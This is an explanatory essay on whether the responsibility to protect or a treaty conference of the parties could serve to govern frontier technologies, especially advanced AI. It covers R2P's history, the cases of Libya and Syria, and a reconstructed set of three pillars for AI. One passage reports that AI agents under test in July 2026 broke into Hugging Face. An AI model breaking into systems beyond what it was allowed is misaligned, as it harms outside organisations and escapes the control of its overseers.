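# Governing frontier technologies through a responsibility to protect or a conference of the parties

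## What are the responsibility to protect and a conference of the parties?

The responsibility to protect (R2P) is a commitment that grew out of the massacres of the 1990s and was endorsed by the UN General Assembly in 2005. Under R2P, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states may act together through the United Nations if it manifestly fails. A conference of the parties (COP) is the standing assembly of all the states that have joined a treaty. COPs grew out of environmental diplomacy after 1972. The best known is the yearly climate conference, but many other treaties have one.

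The responsibility to protect and a conference of the parties are both relevant to governing frontier technologies, which are new technologies whose harms could be large, cross borders and develop faster than existing rules can address them. Examples include synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and advanced AI. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the more capable successors their developers intend to build.

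### Sovereignty as responsibility

UN peacekeepers in Rwanda in 1994 and in Bosnia in 1995 failed to stop mass killings, the latter at Srebrenica. But when NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999, many governments criticised it for violating the ban on the use of force. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* recounts that in 2000 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked member states how they would respond to the next Rwanda if they regarded humanitarian intervention as an unacceptable assault on sovereignty.

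Francis Deng, the Secretary-General's representative on people displaced within their own countries, had already been working on a way around the dilemma, which he called "sovereignty as responsibility". He argued that sovereignty gives a state privileges abroad but also lasting obligations to the people at home. The same year, Canada convened an independent International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which took up Deng's idea and coined the phrase "responsibility to protect" in its 2001 report. The Commission held that each state has the primary responsibility to protect its people. All other states have a residual responsibility, which takes effect when that state is unwilling or unable to protect its people, or is itself the perpetrator.

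Thakur (2024), in *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point*, insists that R2P was more than a new name for humanitarian intervention. He was one of the commissioners and a principal author of the report, so he has a stake in the matter, but he points to a real procedural difference. A state could claim to be carrying out a humanitarian intervention on its own judgement, whereas only the United Nations can authorise force under R2P.

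World leaders adopted a narrower version at their 2005 summit. In paragraph 138 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), they accepted that each state must protect its populations from the four crimes and must prevent those crimes, including incitement to them. Under paragraph 139, the international community "has the responsibility" to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. The leaders also declared themselves "prepared to take collective action", case by case and through the Security Council, if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their populations. On a plain reading, there is a duty to help peacefully but only a stated readiness to impose sanctions or use force. Each of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such action.

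There is no agreed test for when a state is "manifestly failing", the phrase UN reports usually use for the threshold. The leaders named no court or panel to judge whether a state had crossed it, so in practice the Security Council judges by choosing whether to act. In the General Assembly's annual debate on R2P in July 2026, Cuba's delegate objected that there were no clear criteria for who decides when the principle applies, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. Most speakers that day supported the principle.

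The commitment is limited to the four crimes. Genocide means acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. War crimes are serious violations of the law of armed conflict, and crimes against humanity are grave abuses, such as murder or enslavement, within a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Ethnic cleansing, the forcible removal of a group from a territory, is not a separate crime in international law, though it may amount to one of the other three. Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, treated the list as closed until member states decide otherwise. In his 2009 United Nations report, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, he warned that extending R2P to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would "stretch the concept beyond recognition or operational utility". Any proposal to bring AI under R2P has to address this objection.

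Ban also gave the commitment the form in which diplomats now discuss it, which has three pillars:

- Pillar one is the state's own duty to protect everyone in its population, nationals or not.
- Pillar two is the commitment of other states to help it do so, for instance by training officials or building institutions before a crisis.
- Pillar three is the responsibility of states to respond collectively, in a timely and decisive way, when a state is manifestly failing.

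He did not rank the pillars or say they had to be used in a set order. Pillar three is not limited to military action. His example was Kenya in early 2008, where, after a disputed election, outside governments and organisations helped stop the bloodshed without using force.

R2P is a political commitment rather than a treaty, so states have not signed or ratified it and cannot withdraw from it. The United Nations presents it as resting on earlier legal duties, such as the duty to prevent and punish genocide, which bind states regardless of the 2005 summit. R2P has little institutional support. There has been a Special Adviser since 2008, in a post that Thakur describes as still unfunded. The General Assembly has held a yearly debate on R2P since 2018, and 56 member states form a Group of Friends, according to the Secretary-General's latest report, the United Nations' *Sustained implementation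 of the responsibility to protect* (2026). The Security Council invoked R2P over Libya in 2011, but Syria's civil war drew no comparable response, and governments have argued about the principle in light of those two cases ever since.

### The parts of a treaty regime

A COP, by contrast, exists because a treaty creates it. SPREP's *Introduction to Multilateral Environmental Agreements (MEAs)* (2025), a guide from the Pacific islands' environment programme, explains how a treaty becomes binding. Negotiators first agree on a text, which by itself binds no one. Once a state signs, it must not act against the treaty's object and purpose. It becomes fully bound when it has ratified the treaty, usually after its legislature or head of state approves, and enough other states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. A state that stays outside the treaty has no obligations under it.

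Environmental negotiators often start with a framework convention, which Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, describes as setting objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance. Specific targets and detailed rules come in further agreements, usually called protocols, which each state must join separately. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and later to the Paris Agreement. This approach appeals because states can start with what they already agree on. But Matz-Lück cautions that framework conventions and protocols are both subject to ordinary treaty law, so they are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements.

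A conference of the parties (COP) is the part of a treaty regime that continues to work after the treaty is signed. The Institute of International Law, an association of international lawyers, defines it in *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025) as an intergovernmental body that an environmental agreement establishes and that comprises all the parties to it. The Institute confined its resolution to environmental treaties, where COPs are most common, and left open whether the same points hold elsewhere. Some other treaties also have COPs, including the World Health Organization's tobacco convention.

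Most COPs meet every year or every two years, according to Fitzmaurice's *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023). They review how the parties are carrying out the treaty, adopt amendments or protocols, and set up any smaller bodies they need. The climate COP first met in Berlin in March 1995. One of its main tasks, according to the UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)*, is to review the emission inventories and other reports that governments submit and use them to assess the parties' progress. Some COPs decide by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no party formally objects, while others can vote. The tobacco COP must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, it may decide matters of substance by a three-fourths majority.

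A COP can also change what a treaty requires in practice by interpreting it. Fitzmaurice gives an example from European air pollution. Under a protocol on sulphur, states had promised to cut their emissions by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. The text left it unclear whether a state that reached the target could let its emissions rise again. The parties' assembly, called the Executive Body, did not amend the protocol but interpreted the promise to mean that states must stay at or below the reduced level. This interpretation seriously affected which states counted as in breach. Some treaties also let the assembly adopt new binding rules, though most COPs have no general power to do so.

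Several other bodies support the conference. A secretariat of permanent staff prepares the meetings and handles the reports; the climate secretariat is in Bonn. A bureau, a small committee that the COP elects, can act for it between sessions. Subsidiary bodies deal with money, compliance or scientific advice, and their members may be government delegates or experts who serve in a personal capacity. The main scientific body can be separate from the treaty. The climate talks rely on assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is older than the climate convention and not part of it.

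A COP is a meeting of governments, served by a secretariat. Its membership is fixed, its members have legal duties, and at each meeting they account for what they have done since the last one. People often confuse a COP with a summit, partly because heads of government give speeches at the climate COP, but a summit can end with a declaration and no plan to meet again. R2P itself came out of a summit. A COP also differs from a UN agency such as the World Health Organization, which has its own constitution, a director and a large staff who run programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check what governments have declared, whereas a COP mostly relies on what governments report about themselves. A treaty can provide for inspectors as well, but states have to negotiate that separately, and it is usually harder to get.

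### Why advanced AI draws people to both

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. The governments of those few states can regulate the companies directly, while people everywhere else are affected by what the companies build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warned that criminals in one country could use a system from another to write malicious software or design a dangerous chemical, and that an accident in one place could have consequences worldwide. The paper concluded that national regulation might fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it. It added that the states best placed to act might hold back because AI brings geopolitical advantage and opponents of regulation were already using national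 competitiveness as an argument.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers worldwide. Both companies are American, so the case did not pit one government against another. But such agents could also break into a bank or hospital abroad over the internet, and the government there would have had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

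Proposals for dealing with this are numerous. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 of them and sorted them into seven models by what the institution would do:

1. build scientific consensus, as the climate panel does;
2. build political consensus and set norms;
3. coordinate national policy and regulation;
4. enforce standards or restrictions;
5. stabilise relations between states and respond to emergencies;
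6. run joint research;
7. distribute the technology's benefits or access to it.

They put conferences of the parties under the second model, with the G7 and the G20, and their main example of the fourth is the IAEA. They note that under the second model, a body that admits everyone may be slow and agree only to what every member will accept, and that a non-binding agreement may have little effect. Both drawbacks are familiar from climate talks.

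The review's classification fits what most COPs do most of the time, but it understates what a COP can do. In the sulphur case, an assembly of parties decided what a binding duty required, which the G20 cannot do. The categories also overlap. The review lists one proposal, for a UN framework convention on AI modelled on the climate convention, under enforcement because its author also wanted an inspection authority.

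R2P is not one of the seven institutional models because it is a norm. Maas and Villalobos distinguish creating new institutions for AI from applying or adapting norms that states already have, such as human rights law and the doctrine of state responsibility. R2P falls into the second category. It would need adapting, because a faulty or stolen AI system is not in itself one of the four crimes R2P covers. The UN Secretary-General's 2026 report mentions AI, alongside drones, as a technology transforming armed conflict, which is a much narrower concern.

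Under R2P, a state owes protection to its population, and other states owe that population help, and possibly a response, if the state fails. R2P leaves the hard decisions to the Security Council. A COP gives states a forum to work out their duties and review one another's conduct, but it has no duties to review until a treaty creates them. The two models differ most clearly for host states, the states where an AI developer or its computing facilities operate. R2P already applies to every host state, but the duty in paragraph 138 is to the state's own population, not to foreigners whom an AI system might harm. A treaty with a COP could make host states answerable for harm to people anywhere, but it would bind only the states that joined.

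## How has the responsibility to protect fared, and can it be widened?

### From the Commission's report to the 2005 text

Governments endorsed a narrower R2P in 2005 than the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty had proposed in 2001. The commission's report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, divides the responsibility into three duties. The duty to prevent means dealing with the root and immediate causes of a crisis before it puts a population at risk. The duty to react means responding with measures that may include sanctions, international prosecution and, in extreme cases, military force. The duty to rebuild means helping a country recover and reconcile, particularly after an intervention. The commission ranked prevention highest and thought it should get more money and attention.

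They wanted force to be rare, and they set six tests for it, which draw on the old tradition of just war theory:

- Just cause: large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing is happening or is imminently likely.
- Right intention: the main purpose is to halt or avert human suffering.
- Last resort: states have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds for believing that lesser measures would fail.
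- Proportional means: the scale, length and intensity of the operation are the minimum needed to protect people.
- Reasonable prospects: the operation has a fair chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction would.
- Right authority: states ask the Security Council for authorisation before they act.

The just-cause test was broad. The deaths could result from a government's deliberate action, its neglect or its inability to act, and the Commission saw no basic moral difference between a threat from a state and a threat from anyone else. The test expressly included "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes" in which a government could not or would not cope. It also allowed states to act before the killing started if they had clear evidence that it was likely. But it excluded systematic racial discrimination, the jailing of political opponents and military coups.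 The commissioners thought these might justify sanctions but not an invasion.

Thakur distinguishes R2P from humanitarian intervention by saying that only the United Nations can authorise force under R2P. This fits the 2005 text better than the 2001 report. The Commission called the Security Council the best authority available, and it asked the five permanent members not to veto a rescue that had majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. But it also considered alternatives if the Council failed to act. The General Assembly could take up the matter in an emergency session, or a regional organisation could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commissioners also warned that if the Council ignored a shocking enough case, states might act by other means.

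This alarmed many developing countries. Doyle, then an adviser to Kofi Annan, recalls in *The “Responsibility to Protect” and the New Moral Minimum* that no UN venue would host the report's New York launch, so the Commission presented it in a hotel across the street. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 then made governments more suspicious of any intervention.

At the 2005 summit, governments kept the idea that sovereignty carries a responsibility, the emphasis on prevention and the possibility of collective force. They replaced the just-cause test with the four crimes, so a natural disaster or incapacity alone no longer counted. They made the test of authority stricter by leaving the decision solely to the Security Council, and they dropped the other four tests and the request for restraint in using the veto. Thakur thinks the four crimes made the principle clearer but regrets that the duty to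 rebuild weakened when the UN later recast the commitment as three pillars.

Opinion on R2P was also divided, despite the consensus at the summit. Daalder (2007) found that Europeans, Africans and Americans supported the idea that outsiders must step in when a state fails to protect its citizens, but that there was little support among Mexicans, South Asians and Russians, who regarded R2P as unwarranted interference. Not everyone who favoured R2P thought that the summit had created new law. Participants at a 2008 conference that the Stanley Center reported on judged that the wording fell short of a new binding norm.

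### Libya and Syria

In February 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya attacked protesters, and an armed uprising followed. On 17 March, as government troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised states to use force to protect civilians and enforce a no-fly zone, but ruled out a foreign occupation. Doyle points out that there had been no massacre on the scale that would traditionally justify a humanitarian intervention. The Council was trying to prevent one, which made Libya a test of the responsibility to protect.

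NATO kept bombing until the rebels had overthrown the government and killed Gaddafi that October. Many governments that had accepted a mandate to protect civilians complained that NATO had used it to change the regime. According to Thakur, Hardeep Singh Puri, then India's ambassador on the Council, believed that mentioning regime change in the text would have put the resolution in jeopardy. Thakur also writes that many people had called the Kosovo war illegal but legitimate, whereas most developing countries regarded the Libyan operation as legal but illegitimate, because NATO had exceeded its mandate.

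The Commission's tests would not have settled the argument, because both NATO's critics and its defenders could cite the Commission's wording. It wrote that overthrowing a regime is not, as such, a legitimate objective, but that disabling a regime's capacity to harm its own people may be essential, and that what this takes will vary from case to case. Still, the tests would have given the Council a standard for judging the operation, and governments had left them out in 2005. Later in 2011, Brazil tried to fill part of the gap with a proposal called "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would have monitored how states used a mandate, but the proposal met fierce resistance.

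The intervening states also neglected the duty to rebuild. Thakur blames this neglect, more than the bombing, for the disorder that followed in Libya. Barack Obama, then US president, later said that the Europeans should have been more invested in the follow-up.

Syria's uprising began in the same month as the Libyan intervention. Russia and China vetoed draft resolutions on Syria in October 2011, February 2012, July 2012 and May 2014. The last of these drafts would have referred the conflict to the International Criminal Court, and none of the four would have authorised force. Thakur attributes the vetoes to Libya, arguing that after the intervention there, Russia and China would block any text that might eventually lead to regime change.

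This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Russia was an ally of the Syrian government and had its own reasons to shield it. Even before the intervention in Libya, many states had resisted outside judgement of a civil war. In 2009, Sri Lanka's army defeated the Tamil Tigers, a separatist movement, in fighting that had killed some 7,000 civilians that year by UN estimates. Western countries asked the UN Human Rights Council to investigate alleged war crimes by both sides. The Council instead passed a resolution, sponsored by Sri Lanka and supported by 29 developing countries, that called the conflict a domestic matter. Libya gave states that already disliked intervention a precedent to cite, and it turned some undecided states away from R2P.

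### Is the norm dead?

Critics have predicted the death of R2P almost since 2005, and the war in Gaza that began in October 2023 prompted new predictions. Christopher Mott, a foreign policy analyst, called Gaza the final nail in its coffin. Jeremy Moses, a political scientist, argued that the lack of any clear and sustained appeal to R2P over Israel's assault revealed the doctrine's fundamental weaknesses. In *Farewell the Responsibility to Protect?*, Gallagher (2025) discusses both claims and concludes that the norm is in grave crisis but not dead.

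Gallagher starts from a definition by the norms scholars Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, who consider a norm dead when states routinely violate it and no longer refer to it as a guide for what they do. Colonialism and slavery, once accepted practices, are norms that died in this sense. By contrast, governments accused of atrocities deny the charge or call their conduct something else, and none argues that genocide is acceptable. In 2021 the General Assembly voted by 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to place R2P on its formal agenda. Gallagher also compares R2P with the Genocide Convention of 1948, which had so little effect during the Cold War that it could have seemed obsolete. But South Africa relied on it in December 2023 to bring a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice.

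Writing in 2024, Thakur is more confident. He says that policymakers no longer seriously contest the principle and that nobody at the United Nations has tried to rescind it. He expects it to last because people at risk of atrocities will go on demanding protection. By his count, the Security Council referred to R2P in 10 resolutions from 2006 to 2011 and in 88 from 2012 to 2023, so it kept using the term after the intervention in Libya. But the yearly number peaked at 14 in 2015 and had fallen to 4 by 2023.

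The General Assembly also still uses the language of the responsibility to protect. In December 2025, it recalled North Korea's responsibility to protect its population from crimes against humanity, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *R2P References in United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (2025). The Centre, an advocacy and research group that is also the source of Thakur's figures, counts references generously. Its list includes a resolution on terrorism from the same day that only reaffirmed states' primary responsibility to protect people in their territory.

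Neither the votes nor the mentions show that R2P protects anyone. Gallagher warns R2P's defenders against concluding that it is "alive and well" because it is "not dead", and most of his evidence is bleak. Governments often disagree about whether the crimes R2P covers are happening. In 2019, 22 states condemned China's treatment of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and 37 signed a letter praising China's contribution to human rights. Permanent members of the Security Council are themselves accused of committing atrocities or of arming others who do. Gallagher spoke to members of a British government unit for preventing mass atrocities and found that they either knew little about R2P or deliberately avoided the term. Michael Ignatieff, who sat on the Commission with Thakur, has concluded that R2P belongs to a vanished era.

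Gallagher's position fits this record better than Thakur's confidence or the claims that R2P is dead. Governments widely accept the standard, but they seldom act on it against a powerful state or its allies. Extending R2P to a new danger would provide familiar language for discussing it but very little enforcement.

### Weapons, disasters and the climate

*A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter, 2004) is the closest precedent for applying R2P's reasoning to a technology. It proposed that states had a collective duty to stop governments "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring or using nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Lee Feinstein worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, and Anne-Marie Slaughter was an international lawyer at Princeton. They wrote less than a year after the invasion of Iraq, whose stated purpose was to disarm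 Saddam Hussein of weapons that the invaders did not find.

They called their duty a corollary of R2P. They argued that a norm against mass killing should also cover the means of doing it, because the loss of life is equally senseless whether a government kills its people one by one or with a single bomb. They also argued that states should act before the weapon exists, since a nuclear programme is far harder to undo than to prevent. If states recognised the duty, the burden of proof would shift from those who suspect a weapons programme to the suspected government.

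The existing treaties restrict weapons and apply the same rules to every member. Feinstein and Slaughter thought this was a flaw, because it meant treating North Korea like Norway. They wanted states to single out closed societies whose rulers no domestic opponent could restrain. For practical reasons, they limited the duty to cases where action could do some good, so it applied to North Korea but not to China. Most of the measures they proposed fell well short of war. These included security guarantees, economic aid, sanctions on rulers and their families, and searches of suspect cargo. They preferred that the Security Council authorise any use of force. If the Council was paralysed, states should turn to the regional organisation most affected, then to another such as NATO, and only after that to a coalition or a single state.

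Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the Commission, answered Feinstein and Slaughter at a lawyers' conference that April. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) agreed that the nuclear treaty was badly flawed and that prevention mattered. But he objected that their proposed duty judged governments by what they were rather than what they did, and that it set too low a bar for coercion. He thought the proposal took too little account of how hard it is to prove that a threat is real, as Iraq had just shown. He also thought that Feinstein and Slaughter were too ready to bypass the Security Council.

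Evans's most serious objection was that the duty was not a corollary of R2P and could destroy it. The UN Charter offers almost no basis for intervening against atrocities inside a state, and R2P was meant to fill that gap. But the Charter already has rules for threats between states, and these cover weapons of mass destruction. The Commission had worked to confine force to extreme cases so that most governments could accept R2P. Evans feared that R2P would be "strangled at birth" if governments came to see it as part of a much broader licence to intervene. He preferred stricter rules that would bind Norway and North Korea alike.

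Events mostly went the way Evans wanted. Governments said nothing about weapons when they endorsed R2P in 2005, and the Security Council dealt with proliferation under its ordinary powers. In April 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups, and in 2006 the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes. In a later restatement, *The duty to prevent*, Slaughter herself took a stricter line on authority. She compared a state that wants to intervene to a police force that needs a warrant, and placed the duty on the Security Council in particular, though she still directed it at non-democratic regimes.

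Evans's legal point applies to any technology whose harms cross borders. The Security Council can already treat such a technology as a threat to international peace, so advocates of R2P have to explain what the norm would add. Feinstein and Slaughter's best answer was early action. Yet the earlier states act, the less evidence they have that the danger is real. Evans argued that when the evidence is weaker and the threat less imminent, states need wider multilateral support before using coercion.

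In May 2008, France tried to apply R2P to a natural disaster. Cyclone Nargis had struck Myanmar, leaving well over 100,000 people dead or missing, and the military government obstructed foreign relief workers. Within days of the cyclone, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested that the Security Council invoke R2P and have aid delivered without the government's consent. China and Russia opposed Council action, Myanmar's neighbours wanted to negotiate, and the Council authorised nothing. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations and Ban Ki-moon eventually persuaded the generals to admit more aid.

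France would have had a strong case for just cause under the Commission's 2001 report, which covered natural catastrophes, but the 2005 text required it to point to one of the four crimes. Some supporters of the appeal argued that a government that deliberately withholds relief on such a scale may be committing a crime against humanity. That argument applies the existing list of crimes and does not add disasters to R2P. Doyle reads the failure to authorise an intervention in Myanmar as an implicit exclusion of health, climate and natural disasters. This may be too strong, because the Council never voted on the question and aid got in by other means. Still, no government has since persuaded the Council to treat a disaster as an R2P case.

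Extending R2P to climate and ecological harm has had more support from scholars than from governments. Robyn Eckersley, a political theorist, argued in a 2007 article, *Ecological Intervention*, that the reasoning behind humanitarian intervention could in principle justify force to prevent grave environmental damage. Ban rejected any extension to climate change in his 2009 report, and governments backed him when the General Assembly debated it that summer. Egypt's ambassador, speaking for the 118 states of the Non-Aligned Movement, condemned the four crimes but worried that states might stretch R2P beyond them to legitimise interference. China's ambassador said that R2P applied only to the four crimes and that no state should expand it. The resistance to widening R2P came largely from states that accepted its core, since only a handful, including Venezuela, Cuba and North Korea, wanted to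 reject the 2005 commitment outright, according to Doyle.

Climate change also fits R2P's structure badly, because each state's duty is to its own population. An island state losing land to the sea may be doing everything it can, while most of the emissions come from other countries.

### Technology as a tool and as a threat

R2P's supporters have written about technology mainly as a way to protect people. In *New Technology for Peace & Protection* (2016), Lloyd Axworthy, who launched the Commission as Canada's foreign minister, and Walter Dorn, a defence scholar, consider how new devices could help with each of the duties to prevent, react and rebuild. They describe a UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that gave village leaders mobile phones to report signs of an attack. Villagers had previously been told to bang on pots. The mission also began flying unarmed drones in December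 2013. Elsewhere, lawyers had developed a phone app that records atrocities along with the time and place, so that courts can use the footage as evidence.

Such tools could help establish the facts of a case. The Commission had doubted that any institution could put those facts beyond argument, and the Red Cross, the obvious candidate for an impartial judge, had refused the role. But Axworthy and Dorn acknowledge that better information also creates difficulties. A warning obliges governments to respond even when they have few means to do so. Remote cameras can tempt peacekeepers to stay inside their bases, and the data that protect a population can also expose it to surveillance or hackers. The United Nations also had too few analysts in New York to use what it collected. Solving these problems would make R2P easier to carry out as it stands, but would not extend it to any new danger.

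D'Alessandra and Gildea come closer to treating technology as a threat. They examine how digital and cyber technology affects both mass atrocities and efforts to prevent them, which they think earlier work on R2P had neglected. Their approach keeps the existing list of crimes, so the objections to covering climate change or disasters do not apply, because no government has to accept a new category of harm. The 2005 promise to prevent incitement to the four crimes applies to any medium, so a state that lets people use a social network to organise ethnic killing may be failing in its responsibility just as it would if they used a radio station.

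The Commission's original just-cause test could have covered a technology that could kill large numbers of people by accident, because it included deaths from a state's neglect. The 2005 text does not obviously cover such a technology. Among the attempts to widen R2P, only the duty to prevent was aimed at a dangerous technology itself.

### Narrow but deep, or open to change?

Ban argued that R2P should have a narrow scope but a deep response, meaning that states should use every available means against a few crimes. The case for a narrow scope is partly political. Many governments agreed to R2P because the list of crimes was short, and Evans argued that a wider opening for coercion would make agreement less likely. Governments have reason to fear abuse, since Doyle notes that Russia explicitly invoked R2P to justify its 2008 war in Georgia. The case is also legal, because courts apply definitions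 of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity that give states some common basis for deciding whether a government has failed, while "catastrophic technological risk" has no such definition.

The reply is that norms change through use. Gallagher draws on research that treats norms as processes rather than fixed rules. Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz studied four norms that others had declared dead and found that the norms had become obsolete or that states had replaced or modified them, but none had simply vanished. R2P has changed too, most obviously between 2001 and 2005. Doyle adds that repeated use could in time help turn R2P into customary law, which grows out of what states do and believe they are obliged to do, though he thought this had not yet happened.

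This is a good reason to doubt that the 2005 text is final, but it does not show that governments would accept a particular extension. So far they have used their influence mostly to narrow R2P, and its list of four crimes has not changed from 2005 to 2026. The digital case suggests that arguing that a new kind of conduct amounts to one of those crimes is more likely to succeed than proposing a fifth. The alternative is a separate norm that borrows the idea of sovereignty as responsibility without claiming to be part of R2P. This would avoid some of the damage that Evans feared, but the norm would need its own endorsement. R2P needed an international commission, four years of lobbying and a world summit to be endorsed, even though it concerned crimes that every government already condemned.

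## What would a responsibility to protect people from advanced AI require?

### Who has proposed it

Explicit proposals to apply R2P to advanced AI are hard to find. Governments have discussed AI under R2P, but mostly as something that a regime or a militia might use against civilians. At the General Assembly's debate in July 2026, eleven speakers representing 18 states raised the risks of new technologies, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). South Korea's delegate warned that these technologies "are reshaping how atrocity crimes are incited, planned and committed" and asked the UN office for genocide prevention and R2P to adapt its early warnings accordingly. Four speakers worried about drones, autonomous weapons or military AI. These concerns all fall within the four crimes that R2P already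 covers.

A few proposals have a structure like R2P's, in which the state acts first and others step in if it fails, but they justify it differently. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes an international convention listing rights, such as the right to life, that AI systems must not violate. National courts would enforce it against companies. A case would move to the international level only if a state seemed to be breaching the convention or failing to protect those rights adequately. The paper derives the duty from human rights. Under its proposal, a specialised agency would judge whether a state had failed.

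Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a blunter proposal in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. States would agree to prohibit superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) on their own territory. If anyone outside the group tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti justifies this response by the danger superintelligence poses to every country's security, and does not mention R2P.

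In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that governments with the greatest AI capabilities should take more responsibility for AI's risks, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. That month, UN human rights chief Volker Türk said that states where AI is developed or used, and states in its supply chains, should at least agree on common red lines, according to Standart's Bulgarian-language report *ООН с шокиращо предупреждение. Касае изкуствения интелект*. As reported, neither official specified when responsibility would pass from one state to others.

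*What if states don't listen?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who work on existential risks pay almost no attention to sovereignty. They look for technical solutions, incentives and ways to build capacity, and so have little to offer when a state refuses. R2P would add an answer for that situation, though an imperfect one. The version for AI below is a reconstruction from the 2005 commitment and parts of these proposals, and none of the people named here has proposed it.

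### The pillars applied to AI

| Pillar | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The host state | Its own population and, by extension, people abroad whom the AI could harm | License dangerous development, have it tested and halt it if necessary |
| Two | Other states, especially those with AI expertise or a place in the chip supply chain | People in the states that receive help, and anyone a failure there would endanger | Help with testing, incident response and building capacity |
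| Three | All states together, through the United Nations | Everyone whom the host state has left at risk | Respond collectively, by peaceful means first |

Pillar one falls on the host state because it has legal authority over the developer. The host would need a law requiring companies to get a licence before training a system above some level of capability or computing power. It would also need evaluators independent of the company, and an official who can stop the work based on their findings. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect states to make both the manufacturers and the operators of AI systems legally accountable, possibly in specialised courts. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, add that after something has gone wrong, the state must investigate, prosecute the people responsible and give victims a remedy.

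The United States has shown that a host state can stop an AI system. Miotti recounts in Persuasion that the Trump administration made its reviews of new models voluntary, but used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic then had to disable both. The administration acted against foreign users for national security reasons. Under pillar one, a government would use that kind of power whenever a system endangered the public, even if only the developer was using it.

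Pillar two would work differently for AI than it does for atrocities. Help under R2P usually goes to states with weak institutions, but the United States and China, the leading host states for AI, have money and engineers. Other governments can still offer them a second opinion on a dangerous system from evaluators with no stake in the national industry. They can also report what an AI agent did on computers in their own countries, since a hospital or bank that an agent has entered will have records that the developer needs. Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks and to cooperate on testing.

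Help would also go to states that host no developer but may suffer an attack. They need people who can recognise an AI-enabled intrusion, contain it and get systems running again. A few states could help because of what their companies sell. Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them. The Netherlands could therefore have considerable duties under pillar two even if no Dutch company ever trained a frontier model.

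Pillar three needs a definition of "manifestly failing". One workable definition is that the host state knows of a credible finding that a system could cause mass death, has the power to halt work on it, and lets the work continue. A government that lacks the staff to test a system would not meet this definition, because it needs help under pillar two. A government deceived by a developer would not meet it either, at least until it learns the truth.

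Even then, a collective response would mostly mean diplomacy. In the July 2026 debate, Australia and New Zealand said the response to a manifest failure should be timely and decisive. But according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript, they described it as a cooperative effort that works through negotiation, capacity building and mediation. Sanctions or force would need authorization from the Security Council.

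The Security Council veto is the worst practical problem in applying the responsibility to protect to AI. The United States and China host the leading developers, and either could veto a finding against itself. The Council is nevertheless willing to discuss AI, and speakers at its open debate in September 2025 warned that misuse of the technology could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

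The European Union told the July debate that the General Assembly should act when the Council cannot, including through a procedure called Uniting for Peace, which lets the Assembly recommend measures but not order them. The agency that Bajgar and Horenovsky propose would avoid the veto by having its own monitoring and adjudicators, who could rule on whether a state had done too little to prevent harm. However, it could judge only states that had agreed to its authority, while R2P does not require a state's consent.

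### Where AI does not fit

R2P protects people from harm inside their own state, but harm from AI can start in one country and reach another within seconds. *Introducing Jus ante Bellum as a cosmopolitan approach to humanitarian intervention* quotes the 2001 Commission's basic principle, which lists internal war, insurgency, repression and state failure as the causes of harm, all of them domestic. A state could therefore meet its responsibility to its own population while an AI system built on its territory harmed people elsewhere.

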